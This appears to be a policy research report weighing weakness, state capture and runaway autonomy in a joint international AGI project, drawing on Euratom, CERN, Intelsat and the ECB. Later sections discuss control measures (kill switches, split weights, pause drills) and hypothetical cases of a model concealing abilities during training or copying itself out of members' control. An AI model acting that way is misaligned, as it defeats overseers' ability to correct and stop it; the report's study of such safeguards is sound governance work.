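Euratom shows that states can give an organization sweeping legal powers and still leave it weak. The six founders of the Common Market created it by treaty in 1957 to build a nuclear industry together. The treaty made Euratom the legal owner of the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use. Its supply agency had the exclusive right to sign contracts for nuclear materials, and Euratom ran its own research centers.

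The founders also wrote careful voting rules for the research budget. France and West Germany had 30 votes each, Italy 23, Belgium 9, the Netherlands 7 and Luxembourg 1, and a budget needed 67 votes to pass. If France objected, the other five could outvote it by 70 to 30. But the research program itself required unanimity, so France could still stop the work by voting against the program.

The Euratom treaty set aside $215 million for the first five years, and the members agreed on a larger program for the next five. By then France and West Germany were developing their own reactors, and each wanted Euratom's money to support its national choices. When the second program ended in 1967, the members could not agree on a third. Euratom operated on one-year programs until 1973, while many of its researchers had no clear task.

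Governments also got around the treaty's strongest powers. The community's ownership of nuclear material meant little in practice, because users kept an unlimited right to use what they had lawfully acquired. French bodies made supply deals without going through the agency, and in 1971 the Court of Justice ruled that France had broken the treaty. In 1961, Charles de Gaulle's government declined to renominate Étienne Hirsch, the French president of Euratom's commission, who had tried to use the organization's powers fully.

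Euratom's inspectors still check civil nuclear material across the EU. Inspection has gone much better than joint development. It gave governments confidence in one another without requiring any of them to give up a national reactor program. The treaty also exempted material for defense, so the inspectors could not check what France cared about most.

In Lall's terms, Euratom had extensive de jure autonomy but much less de facto autonomy. It is less clearly a case of state capture, because although members tried to steer its research toward their own industries, they achieved more by ignoring it.

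### What CERN's staff control

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, under a convention they signed in 1953. Each member has one vote in the governing council, which adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority. Members pay according to national income, mostly in cash. The director-general's staff design the machines, place the contracts and assemble the parts.

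When Amaldi criticized ELDO, he had in mind how it differed from CERN. At CERN, as Krige and Russo report, scientists and engineers from all the member countries had helped define the project from the start, and firms competed for contracts on merit. ELDO's founders had assigned the work before the organization existed.

CERN has also had trouble getting its members to agree. In 1968 Britain refused to help build its next big accelerator, and the other members could not agree on where to put it. John Adams, the engineer in charge, then proposed a cheaper design beside the existing laboratory, where an older machine could feed particles into the new one. The members approved it in 1971, with Britain taking part. Adams had changed the plan to suit both the laboratory and the governments, and it did not go ahead until the governments agreed.

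The Large Hadron Collider, which CERN used to discover the Higgs boson, also ran late. Germany led a push to cut members' payments in 1996, and a review in 2001 found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million Swiss francs more than the planned 2.6 billion. CERN borrowed money and moved the opening from 2005 to 2007. The machine started in September 2008, broke down nine days later and produced its first collisions in late 2009. Its cost overrun of less than a fifth was small compared with those of ELDO and ITER.

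This makes CERN the best evidence that a central staff with real authority can build something difficult without escaping its members' control. But it is also the project with the least to fight over, because its convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results. A government has little reason to seize a discovery it can read about in a journal, and a departing member cannot take a commercial lead with it.

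### Intelsat and the American majority

Intelsat owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites, which had commercial and political value. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for AI because the project worked. The United States, western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and had worldwide coverage by 1969.

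Members invested in proportion to their expected use of the system and voted by the same shares. The 1964 agreement gave the United States 61 percent, the Europeans 30.5 percent, and Canada, Japan and Australia a combined 8.5 percent. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent, but this seems to be a slip. The agreement was meant to keep the United States just above half even after new members diluted everyone's share by up to 17 percent, and a 60.1 percent share could have fallen below half.

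The United States could block any decision, and important decisions needed another 12.5 points on top of the American votes. If Europe voted as a bloc against a satellite contract, Canada, Japan and Australia could add only 8.5 points, so the contract would fail. After 60 days, however, decisions on budgets, contracts and launches needed only 8.5 additional points, so the United States and those three countries could approve them without Europe. Europe could therefore delay such decisions but not block them permanently.

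The United States had other advantages in Intelsat too. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created, managed the system and cast the American votes. Firms competed for contracts on price and quality, which favored American firms at the time. The American government wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it got the type of satellite that best suited those aims. European governments asked for equal rights in 1964. According to the Belgian foreign minister, whom Krige and Russo quote, the United States replied that it could not treat a partner with nothing to add as an equal. That reply helped persuade Europeans that they needed their own rocket. A decade later, the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially.

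All this supports the view that Intelsat was an instrument of the United States. But it can also be seen as a success of shared control, because members had free access to the inventions and technical data and made most decisions unanimously. Poor countries also benefited from rules against price discrimination. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, Intelsat took over management from COMSAT by 1979. The agreements also capped the American share of the vote at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system.

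The loss of the American majority is weaker evidence of shared control than it seems. Forethought explains that the United States expected this loss and accepted it in return for control during the first few years, when members would choose the technology. They had made that choice by 1973.

State capture, as defined here, also requires harm to the organization's stated purpose. Intelsat's purpose was to provide a single global system open to all states, and it did so within five years. The satellites that suited American foreign policy also suited poor countries, because they needed cheaper ground stations. Europeans had good reason to resent the terms, but they mainly lost a share of the industry, which Intelsat did not exist to provide. The United States undoubtedly dominated Intelsat in its early years, and a European space minister in 1966 would have called that capture, but capture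 has not been proven.

Intelsat's members turned it into a private company in 2001, after regional satellites and fiber-optic cables had taken much of its business and the end of the Cold War had reduced American interest. It did not fail in any of the ways compared here.

### The European Central Bank

Members could control the staff of all five projects. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, is the best example for anyone who fears losing that control. EU law forbids it to take instructions from governments. It earns its own income and can create money. Its executives serve a single eight-year term, and governments cannot dismiss them over policy. Changing its mandate would require all EU member states to agree on a new treaty text and ratify it.

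The bank has used this freedom boldly. In August 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, the bank's president and his designated successor, Mario Draghi, wrote to the Italian government to urge budget cuts and changes in the rules on wage bargaining and dismissals. Labor law is outside the bank's mandate, but Italy needed the bank to keep buying its bonds. In July 2012 Draghi, by then president, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. From 2015 the bank and the euro area's national central banks bought government and other public-sector bonds, and by late 2019 they held about €2.1 trillion of them.

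Germany's constitutional court ruled in May 2020 that the bank had exceeded its powers because it had not shown that these purchases were proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice had already found them lawful. The bank supplied further documents, the German parliament said it was satisfied, and the purchases continued.

Even this is not clearly runaway autonomy. The members as a group never tried to stop the purchases, and the German government had defended them in court. Most governments were probably relieved that the bank acted, because they could not agree on how to rescue one another. If they had objected, though, a single country that benefited from the policy could have blocked a treaty change to stop it, and the bank could have continued against their wishes.

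A joint AI project would resemble the ECB in some respects. It would have a fairly small, rich membership and do technical work that few outsiders could check. It might also have to make quick decisions in secret, and if it sold its services, it might stop depending on members for money.

However, a joint AI project would differ greatly from the ECB. Governments made the ECB independent because they did not trust themselves to keep inflation low. It has a simple target that anyone can check against published prices. Most of the people who vote on its policy are heads of national central banks, whom each country chooses for itself. The ECB also needs very little from governments day to day, while an AI project would need chips, electricity, building permits and export licenses, all of which members could withhold. The ECB's independence came from a treaty that gave it legal protection and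 its own funds. Euratom's treaty also gave it strong powers, but Euratom still needed unanimous agreement for each new research program.

### How the six compare

In this table, "severe" means the problem kept the organization from doing a large part of its work, and "some" means the problem caused clear but limited damage.

| Organization | Who controlled the main contracts | Weakness | State capture | Runaway autonomy |
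|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELDO | National governments | Severe, mainly in authority | Some, by several members for their own industries | None found |
| ITER | Members' domestic agencies | Severe, mainly in authority | Some, in how members divided the work | None found, though the schedules raise doubts |
| Euratom | Its own commission for joint research, governments for national programs | Severe in development, little in inspection | Disputed, since members mostly bypassed it | None found |
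| CERN | Its own staff | Some, when members cut or delayed money | None found | None found |
| Intelsat | COMSAT, then its own staff | Little until competitors arrived | Disputed | None found |
| European Central Bank | Not a construction project | None found | Disputed between creditor and debtor countries | Disputed |

Three of the five technology projects were severely weak, and in all three, members had kept control of the important work or could veto it. The two that did best, CERN and Intelsat, each had a single manager that could place contracts across borders. CERN's manager answered to all the members, while Intelsat's was at first a company from the dominant member.

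### What so few cases can show

If we treated the five projects as a random sample, we could estimate probabilities with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case with the outcome and one without it. The probability of severe weakness would be four in seven, or 57 percent, and that of runaway autonomy one in seven, or 14 percent. If we also included the ECB, a doubtful case, and counted it as a runaway, the estimate for runaway autonomy would nearly double to two in eight, or 25 percent.

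As with the surveys of UN bodies, finding no runaways in a small sample does not rule out a high rate. Even if 45 percent of such projects became runaways, about one in twenty random samples of five would include none.

The five cases are not a random sample. People remember them because they were ambitious, and Forethought chose Intelsat to prove that a joint project could succeed. One success can prove that, but it is weak evidence of how often others would. The cases are also not independent, so they contain less information than five unrelated ones would. Europeans wanted ELDO's rocket partly because of how the United States had treated them over Intelsat, and Euratom is the EU's legal member of ITER.

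The set also leaves out projects that states considered too dangerous to share. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The stakes were probably closer to those of frontier AI than in any of the five cases, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, so nobody learned how such a body would have behaved.

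A few well-documented cases can show how a joint project goes wrong, but not how likely it is to happen again. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that a comparison can be valuable even when the technologies differ a great deal, for example as a warning about arrangements that will not work. ELDO and ITER provide that kind of warning. When each government builds its own piece and the center cannot overrule any of them, the pieces may not fit. We can trace how this happened in both projects, and the mechanism is not peculiar to rockets or fusion.

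### Building a larger sample

A fuller dataset should begin with a rule for which cases to include, so that nobody can pick them to suit an argument. The rule could cover every project since 1945 in which two or more governments agreed to build or run a costly technology together, as well as proposals that failed before they started. The dataset would then include the Concorde airliner, the Eurofighter, the International Space Station, the Galileo navigation satellites and many less famous projects.

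For each project and each year, researchers would need to record:

- the first cost estimate and the latest one, in the same prices
- how much members paid in cash and how much in parts
- who could place contracts and dismiss the head
- how many votes it took to approve a plan, and how many to reverse a staff decision
- which members threatened to leave, and what they got for staying

Yearly records matter because a single mark for an organization's whole life would hide changes. Intelsat, for example, would get different marks for American control in 1965 and 1980. Researchers should also pair each joint project with a national one of similar difficulty, as the American accelerator suggests, to separate problems caused by sharing from those caused by building something new. At least two people should mark each case independently. If they often disagree about what counts as capture, the totals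 will not mean much.

The dataset would also need to cover failures other than weakness, capture and runaway autonomy, such as the theft of technology. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together, and the company they set up, Urenco, is still a commercial success. But in the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to make nuclear weapons.

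## Which failure to expect and guard against in a joint AI project

Nobody has assembled such a dataset, but European governments have started a joint AI project without one. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a nonprofit research laboratory. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

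EFAI, a planned European lab for frontier AI models, is the closest thing so far to a joint AI project. It has initial funding of over €1 billion and should begin operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

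The laboratory is probably already late. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that France, Germany and the Commission would launch a "European Frontier AI initiative" in late March. EFAI appears to be the same project under a new name, and if so, its launch slipped by eight months. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, estimates in *Frontier AI initiative* that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year. At that rate, after an eight-month delay, a fixed budget buys less than half of what it would have bought on time. Better algorithms could slow the rise, and EFAI's public computing time may be worth a great deal, so it is too early to call the laboratory weak.

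Other official cooperation is mostly about rules, research and data centers, and none of the following efforts would build a frontier system. The EU has invited bids for up to seven AI data centers in a €30 billion program. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported in July that the program had commitments of only about €1 billion and would depend on American chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Daws (2026), in *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*, reported in October that seventeen countries had endorsed a common government agenda for AI research. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for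 AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes a UN scientific panel on AI, a UN-sponsored dialogue among governments, and a Chinese proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

### A plan with nine founders and an American majority

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a far more ambitious project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He favors the project only tentatively and expects many of the details to be wrong.

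The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later.

Votes follow shares in the project. The United States would get 52 percent and the other eight founders a combined 15 percent. The plan reserves 10 percent for countries that agree not to train their own frontier models, and later investors can buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies may invest but not vote.

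Ordinary business needs only a simple majority of votes, so the United States could decide it alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include which company builds the system, what basic limits govern its behavior, when to deploy it, and whether to release its weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

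Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that giving the other countries a say in only a few decisions should make the project more acceptable to the United States and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

The plan also relies on technical controls. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of all nine founders could access. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of the key, so that unlocking them would require at least six founders.

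MacAskill's stated reason for the kill switches and split weights is that the United States might seize the data centers once AGI exists. The other entries in this table follow from how each feature would work.

| Feature | Mainly guards against | Could make worse |
|---|---|---|
| American majority on ordinary business | Weakness, through slow decisions | State capture |
| Two-thirds rules for major decisions | State capture | Weakness, through deadlock |
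| Kill switches for all founders | State capture, and also runaway autonomy | Weakness, if one government can stop the work alone |
| Split weights | State capture and theft, and also runaway autonomy | Weakness, through delay |
| Ban on members' frontier training outside the project | Weakness, through competition for money and talent | The harm from capture or runaway autonomy |
| Profits for investors | Weakness, through lack of money | Runaway autonomy, if sales replace members' payments |
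| A temporary treaty | Capture or runaway autonomy that becomes permanent | Weakness, if work stalls as the treaty nears its end |

The two-thirds voting threshold may restrain the United States less than it seems to. With 52 percent of the shares, the United States would need nearly 15 more points if every share carried a vote, and the other founders together have exactly 15. But shares bought by companies carry no votes. If companies bought all of the last 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, enough to pass the threshold alone. Only the rule requiring six founders would still restrain it, and MacAskill's draft treaty omits that rule, so anyone adapting the plan should restore it.

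The meaning of "deploy" matters just as much. A project could keep a powerful system off the market and use it internally to design the next one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which studies a project run by the American government alone, warns that catastrophic risks can arise during training or internal use. If internal use counts as ordinary business, the United States could approve the riskiest step without the other members.

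No feature in the plan is aimed mainly at the project's own staff or the company it hires. Choosing the company is a major decision, and if replacing it is one too, any four founders could stop the other five from dismissing it.

### A project that turns into a government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. If so, the history of international organizations is a poor guide to what would happen. Governments could always close those organizations or cut off the outside people, money and supplies they needed. A project with sufficiently capable AI might eventually need very little from outside.

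The argument has three main premises:

- Alignment works, meaning that the AI does what its developers intend. Someone then has to decide what that is, and the obvious authority is the project's governing board. The board would control the AI and whatever later systems the AI builds.
- The jump in capability is large. AI that can do AI research speeds up the making of better AI, in a process called an intelligence explosion, and the project soon has a system far more capable than people.
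- Nobody checks the project in time. Rivals do not catch up, and governments do not use force or cut off supplies while they still can.

MacAskill and Hadshar think that if all three hold, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a comparable system. This could happen without anyone having planned it. The project could still give the power away, but only if it chose to.

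How much power a joint project gained would depend on how fast AI progress was, how long it lasted and how far the project could go without outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A coalition is more likely than a single country to become one, since it has more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the entire chip supply chain. Adding countries therefore weakens outside checks on the project and makes its internal checks more important.

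A de facto world government would be a case of runaway autonomy only if managers or a contractor controlled the system against the members' wishes. If the board stayed in charge, the members would control the system they had funded, and countries outside the project would bear the danger. If the United States took sole control, that would be state capture. The possibility of a de facto world government therefore greatly raises the potential harm from both capture and runaway autonomy, but it gives little indication of which is more likely.

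Assuming alignment also leaves out a worse outcome. If alignment fails, the members may be unable to correct the AI itself, whatever the staff want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats this loss of human control as a separate danger from war or defeat by a rival.

Researchers disagree about how large the jump would be. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI experts saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Skeptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat an attempt to neutralize another state's nuclear weapons, and that even a superhuman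 system would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

### What members would still control

The simplest reply to the world-government argument is that the project would have no territory. Its data centers would be in member countries and use their power grids. Its staff would live under members' laws, and members would license the export of its chips and chipmaking machines.

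Some of these controls work faster than others. A government can stop a data center at once by cutting its power. Blocking chip exports doesn't affect chips already installed, so it would hold back the next system much more than the present one. Recalling staff would have mattered a great deal at ELDO or CERN, but it matters less if AI does most of the research.

The members also have to know that something is wrong, and agree on it, before they lose the ability to act. Physical control of the sites would not be enough if someone had copied the weights to computers elsewhere, or if a capable system had copied itself. Switching off the project's AI would also do more damage as hospitals, banks and armies came to rely on it. The members might still have a working switch but be unable to use it without doing too much harm, which would meet the definition of runaway autonomy.

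On balance, physical control is a strong reason to think runaway autonomy is unlikely in the early years, when the project will constantly need new supplies. But individual states hold these controls, which makes capture by a host state more likely. An American government that can cut the power to a data center in Texas to stop disobedient managers can also send in its own people to take it over.

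### How weakness could become dangerous

Weakness was the most common serious problem in past technology projects. A satellite launcher that never reaches orbit does limited harm, but a weak joint AI project could do far more. MacAskill lists bureaucracy as a drawback of a joint project compared with a purely American one, and warns that it could make the project fall behind competitors or, through incompetence, lead to an AI takeover.

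The project's engineers might discover, three weeks into a training run, that the model is concealing some of its abilities. Stopping the run would waste $2 billion. The managers want instructions, but the board meets in a month, two governments want their own experts to look first, and a rival is about to release something better. The project can't make a good decision in time, even though nobody has escaped anyone's control, and the pressure from the rival favors continuing the run.

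Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to be first encourages developers to cut back on safety. A joint project is meant to relieve this pressure by bringing the main developers together, but this works only if outsiders cannot catch up. MacAskill's draft treaty would require members to get permission for any training run above 10^27 calculations, and would bar countries that ignored the limit from AI-related trade. As algorithms improve, a rival might build something dangerous with fewer calculations. The draft lets the project adjust the limit, but a slow project would adjust it late.

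Security could suffer too, since a secret shared among nine governments could leak from any of them. If each had a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches were unrelated, the chance of at least one would be about 17 percent. Splitting the weights helps, because a thief would need six of the nine parts. But it doesn't protect a training method that an engineer can memorize, which is closer to what Khan took from Urenco's supplier. It also protects the weights less well while the model is running, because the computers must have them in usable form.

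In favor of joint projects, Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. Nine governments can provide more protection than one company can pay for. Whether the project would be safer than a company depends on whether its members accept common security rules, and a weak secretariat could not force them to accept any.

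Weakness can also lead to capture. If a joint project kept missing its goals while China advanced, an American president would have an obvious argument for taking over the American half. The contractor would probably be American too. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept government contracts, might be enough to put AI development under federal control, although lawyers dispute this. The kill switches and split weights would make a takeover harder, but a government that had lost patience could start again with the same engineers.

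### Comparing the expected harm

The expected harm of a failure is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a joint project has a 50 percent chance of severe weakness and a 5 percent chance of runaway autonomy. Weakness is then ten times as likely, so runaway autonomy has the greater expected harm only if it would be more than ten times as bad.

The less likely runaway autonomy is compared with weakness, the worse it would have to be to become the greater concern. If its chance were 1 percent, it would have to be more than 50 times as bad as weakness. With the rough estimates from the five technology projects, 57 percent for weakness and 14 percent for runaway autonomy, it would have to be about four times as bad, though five cases are thin evidence for either figure.

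The comparison also has to include state capture. In the table, severe weakness counts as one unit of harm and capture as three. The chances of the different failures need not add up to 100 percent, because a project can fail in more than one way or not at all.

| Assumptions | Weakness | State capture | Runaway autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of 50, 20 and 5 percent; runaway autonomy 8 times as bad as weakness | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
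| The same chances; runaway autonomy 30 times as bad | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| A project with one dominant member: 30, 40 and 5 percent; 8 times as bad | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| A small laboratory with no dominant member: 70, 10 and 1 percent; 8 times as bad | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Each failure could be the main risk under some reasonable assumptions, and which one is depends as much on the project's design as on the general record of international organizations. An American majority would make MacAskill's project quicker to act than EFAI might be, but also much easier for one state to use for its own ends. Someone advising EFAI should therefore worry first about money and slow decisions, while someone advising Canada on whether to join MacAskill's project should worry first that the United States would use it this way.

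Believers in the world-government argument may object that these harms are far too small, and that runaway autonomy could be a hundred or a million times as bad as a stalled project. That would be decisive if weakness only ever wasted money, but a weak project can also lose its weights to a thief or train a system it cannot control. If those disasters and runaway autonomy each do 100 units of harm, and the chances stay at 50 and 5 percent, weakness has the larger expected harm when more than one weak project in eleven ends in disaster. That threshold rises only to about one in ten, however large the harm of a disaster becomes.

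So the disagreement is more about how often a weak project would end as badly as a runaway one than about how terrible a runaway one would be. There is no good evidence on how often that would happen, since no joint project has trained a frontier system. One in eleven seems too high for a laboratory that never gets near the frontier, but it could easily be too low for one that gets there with poor security and a board that can't decide.

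### From weak to hard to control

The risks would change so much over a project's life that a single estimate for the whole period would hide the differences. At the start, the project has no powerful system that could help it escape its members' control. The members own the sites, pay the bills and can leave, and the project may fail because two finance ministries pay late. Later, if it succeeds, it may earn its own income, hold the only frontier system and use that system for most of its research. Its members will then know less about its work than its managers do, and will lose more by stopping it than they would have at the start.

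Suppose that in each of the first five years the chance of severe weakness is 15 percent and the chance of escape is 0.1 percent, and that afterwards each is 3 percent a year. Escape would then deserve more attention in an early year only if it were more than 150 times as bad as weakness, but in a later year it would deserve more attention if it were worse at all.

Founders write the rules in the early years, when weakness is the only problem they can see. They will be tempted to give managers secure funding and broad powers to get the project moving, and those powers may outlast the problem, as the WHO's travel warnings outlasted SARS. Under a six-of-nine rule, four founders can block a vote, so they can preserve a power that continues until members revoke it or end one that expires unless members renew it.

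MacAskill's plan includes an expiry date, but it could come too late. The members would have to replace the first treaty within five years of building AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. If progress after AGI is as fast as the world-government argument assumes, the struggle for control could be over within months. If one state controlled the system by the time the treaty expired, it would have no reason to offer the others fair terms. Renegotiating would do more good before AGI, for example when AI first does half of the project's research, while every member still has something the others need.

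The opposite mistake is to design the project from the start as though it were about to take over the world. A project with nine vetoes, no income of its own and a budget that members renew every year would probably resemble Euratom after 1967, and governments that wanted frontier AI would build it elsewhere. The members would then have no say over the frontier system.

### Remedies that work against each other

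The usual remedy for weakness is secure money and enough authority to use it, but both loosen the members' control. A project that sells access to its AI can keep running when members pay their dues late, and for the same reason it can ignore what those members want. Lall's finding that freer organizations get better ratings supports giving staff some freedom, though none of the organizations Lall studied controlled anything as dangerous as the project's AI.

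Whether to adopt a remedy depends on how much it changes the risk of each failure, not just on which failure has the larger expected harm. A project might have a 50 percent chance of weakness and a 5 percent chance of runaway autonomy, which would be eight times as bad. If the harm from weakness counts as 1, weakness has the larger expected harm, 0.50 against 0.40. But if guaranteed funding would cut the chance of weakness to 30 percent and raise the chance of runaway autonomy to 8 percent, total expected harm would rise from 0.90 to 0.94, so the founders should refuse the guarantee. If runaway autonomy were only five times as bad, the total would fall from 0.75 to 0.70 and they should accept. The guarantee breaks even when runaway autonomy is a little under seven times as bad as weakness, although the two failures initially have equal expected harm at ten times.

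Measures against capture can conflict with both other goals. Giving every founder its own kill switch would protect the others from the United States and from rogue managers, but it would also let any of the nine governments halt the project as leverage in a trade dispute. Requiring six founders to agree would prevent this, but a host state with three allies could then block a shutdown. A possible compromise is to let any three founders order a short pause of, say, two weeks, and require six to extend it. A pause that short would do little harm if ordered by mistake, and it would give the founders time to find out what is happening.

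Some measures help with more than one failure because they do not simply move power between the members and the staff.

The members could fund the project in prepaid two-year stages, paying the full cost of each stage into a separate account before it begins. Late dues would then not affect staff during a stage, and the next stage would need a new vote. The authority to train a more capable system should expire with the stage, but money for salaries, security and safety testing should continue for some months after it. A deadlock would then stop the dangerous work without driving away the people who keep it safe.

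A lock on the model weights that takes six of nine keyholders to open splits technical control. It binds the host state, the contractor and the managers alike, and needs no court to enforce it. Work can continue even if three keyholders are absent or unwilling. The founders would have to be able to use the lock quickly, or they would soon be asked to leave it open.

A joint AI project should send reports to all its founders quickly and at the same moment. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reports at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Technical staff would also have protected ways to dissent. The urgent reports could follow the example of CRITIC, the American system for sending critical intelligence to the president, which cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. With fast,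 simultaneous reports, the board could act sooner, managers could hide less, and the United States would not get private briefings like those Stone found it received at the IMF.

Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends setting the risk thresholds at which work must stop, and requiring developers to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. If the members agree on the thresholds beforehand, they do not have to negotiate them during a crisis, when a slow board does the most harm, and managers cannot claim that nobody told them to stop.

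The Centre for Future Generations advises EFAI to move away from consensus, citing the experience of earlier European ventures. Majority voting speeds up approvals and makes staff decisions easier to reverse. It does less to prevent capture, so a project with one very large member would still need a voting rule that counts founders as well as shares.

Each of these measures has drawbacks. If nine governments get the same information, any of them could leak it, and a lock that six founders must open will sometimes delay urgent repairs. But these measures are a better starting point than choosing between a strong secretariat and an obedient one.

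### Early evidence that should change the estimate

An early sign is good evidence if one kind of project shows it much more often than another. A late launch is poor evidence because almost every big project is late. If 90 percent of projects that turn out weak start late, and 70 percent of the others do too, a late start raises the estimated chance of weakness only from 50 to 56 percent. EFAI's apparent eight-month delay should therefore worry its founders only a little.

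Stronger signs of weakness would be members expanding their own frontier programs after joining, contributions going unpaid mid-stage, engineers leaving for private companies, and the board repeatedly postponing the same safety decision. The best early test for EFAI is to compare the computing time its researchers receive in 2027 and 2028 with what governments promised.

Signs of capture would include a host state keeping other members' inspectors out of a data center, nationals of one country holding every post that controls access to the weights, or one government using a new system before the others know it exists. Another sign would be a dispute over whether internal use counts as deployment, especially if the largest member insists that it does not.

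Signs that a project will escape its members' control are likely to be subtler. Members should be more alarmed when managers withhold a bad test result than when they ask for a bigger budget. Suppose managers withhold such a result in 60 percent of projects that later escape control and in 15 percent of other projects. Discovering one withheld result would then raise the estimated probability of runaway autonomy from 5 percent to about 17 percent. If the estimate for weakness stayed at 50 percent, runaway autonomy would be the larger concern if it were more than about three times as bad as weakness, down from ten times.

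Members should also watch how much they could still do without the project's help. Even if everyone behaves well, members will have less control if the project's AI writes the reports they use to supervise the project, if sales cover most of its costs, or if no outside expert can check its work.

A long period without disobedience would be only mildly reassuring, because managers may be obeying out of fear of controls that the members are slowly losing. Drills would provide better evidence. Twice a year, without warning, the founders could order a pause and check how long the machines take to stop, whether every site complies, and whether six governments can produce their parts of the key. If the stopping time rises from one hour to three days, the members will know that their control is weakening before they have lost it.
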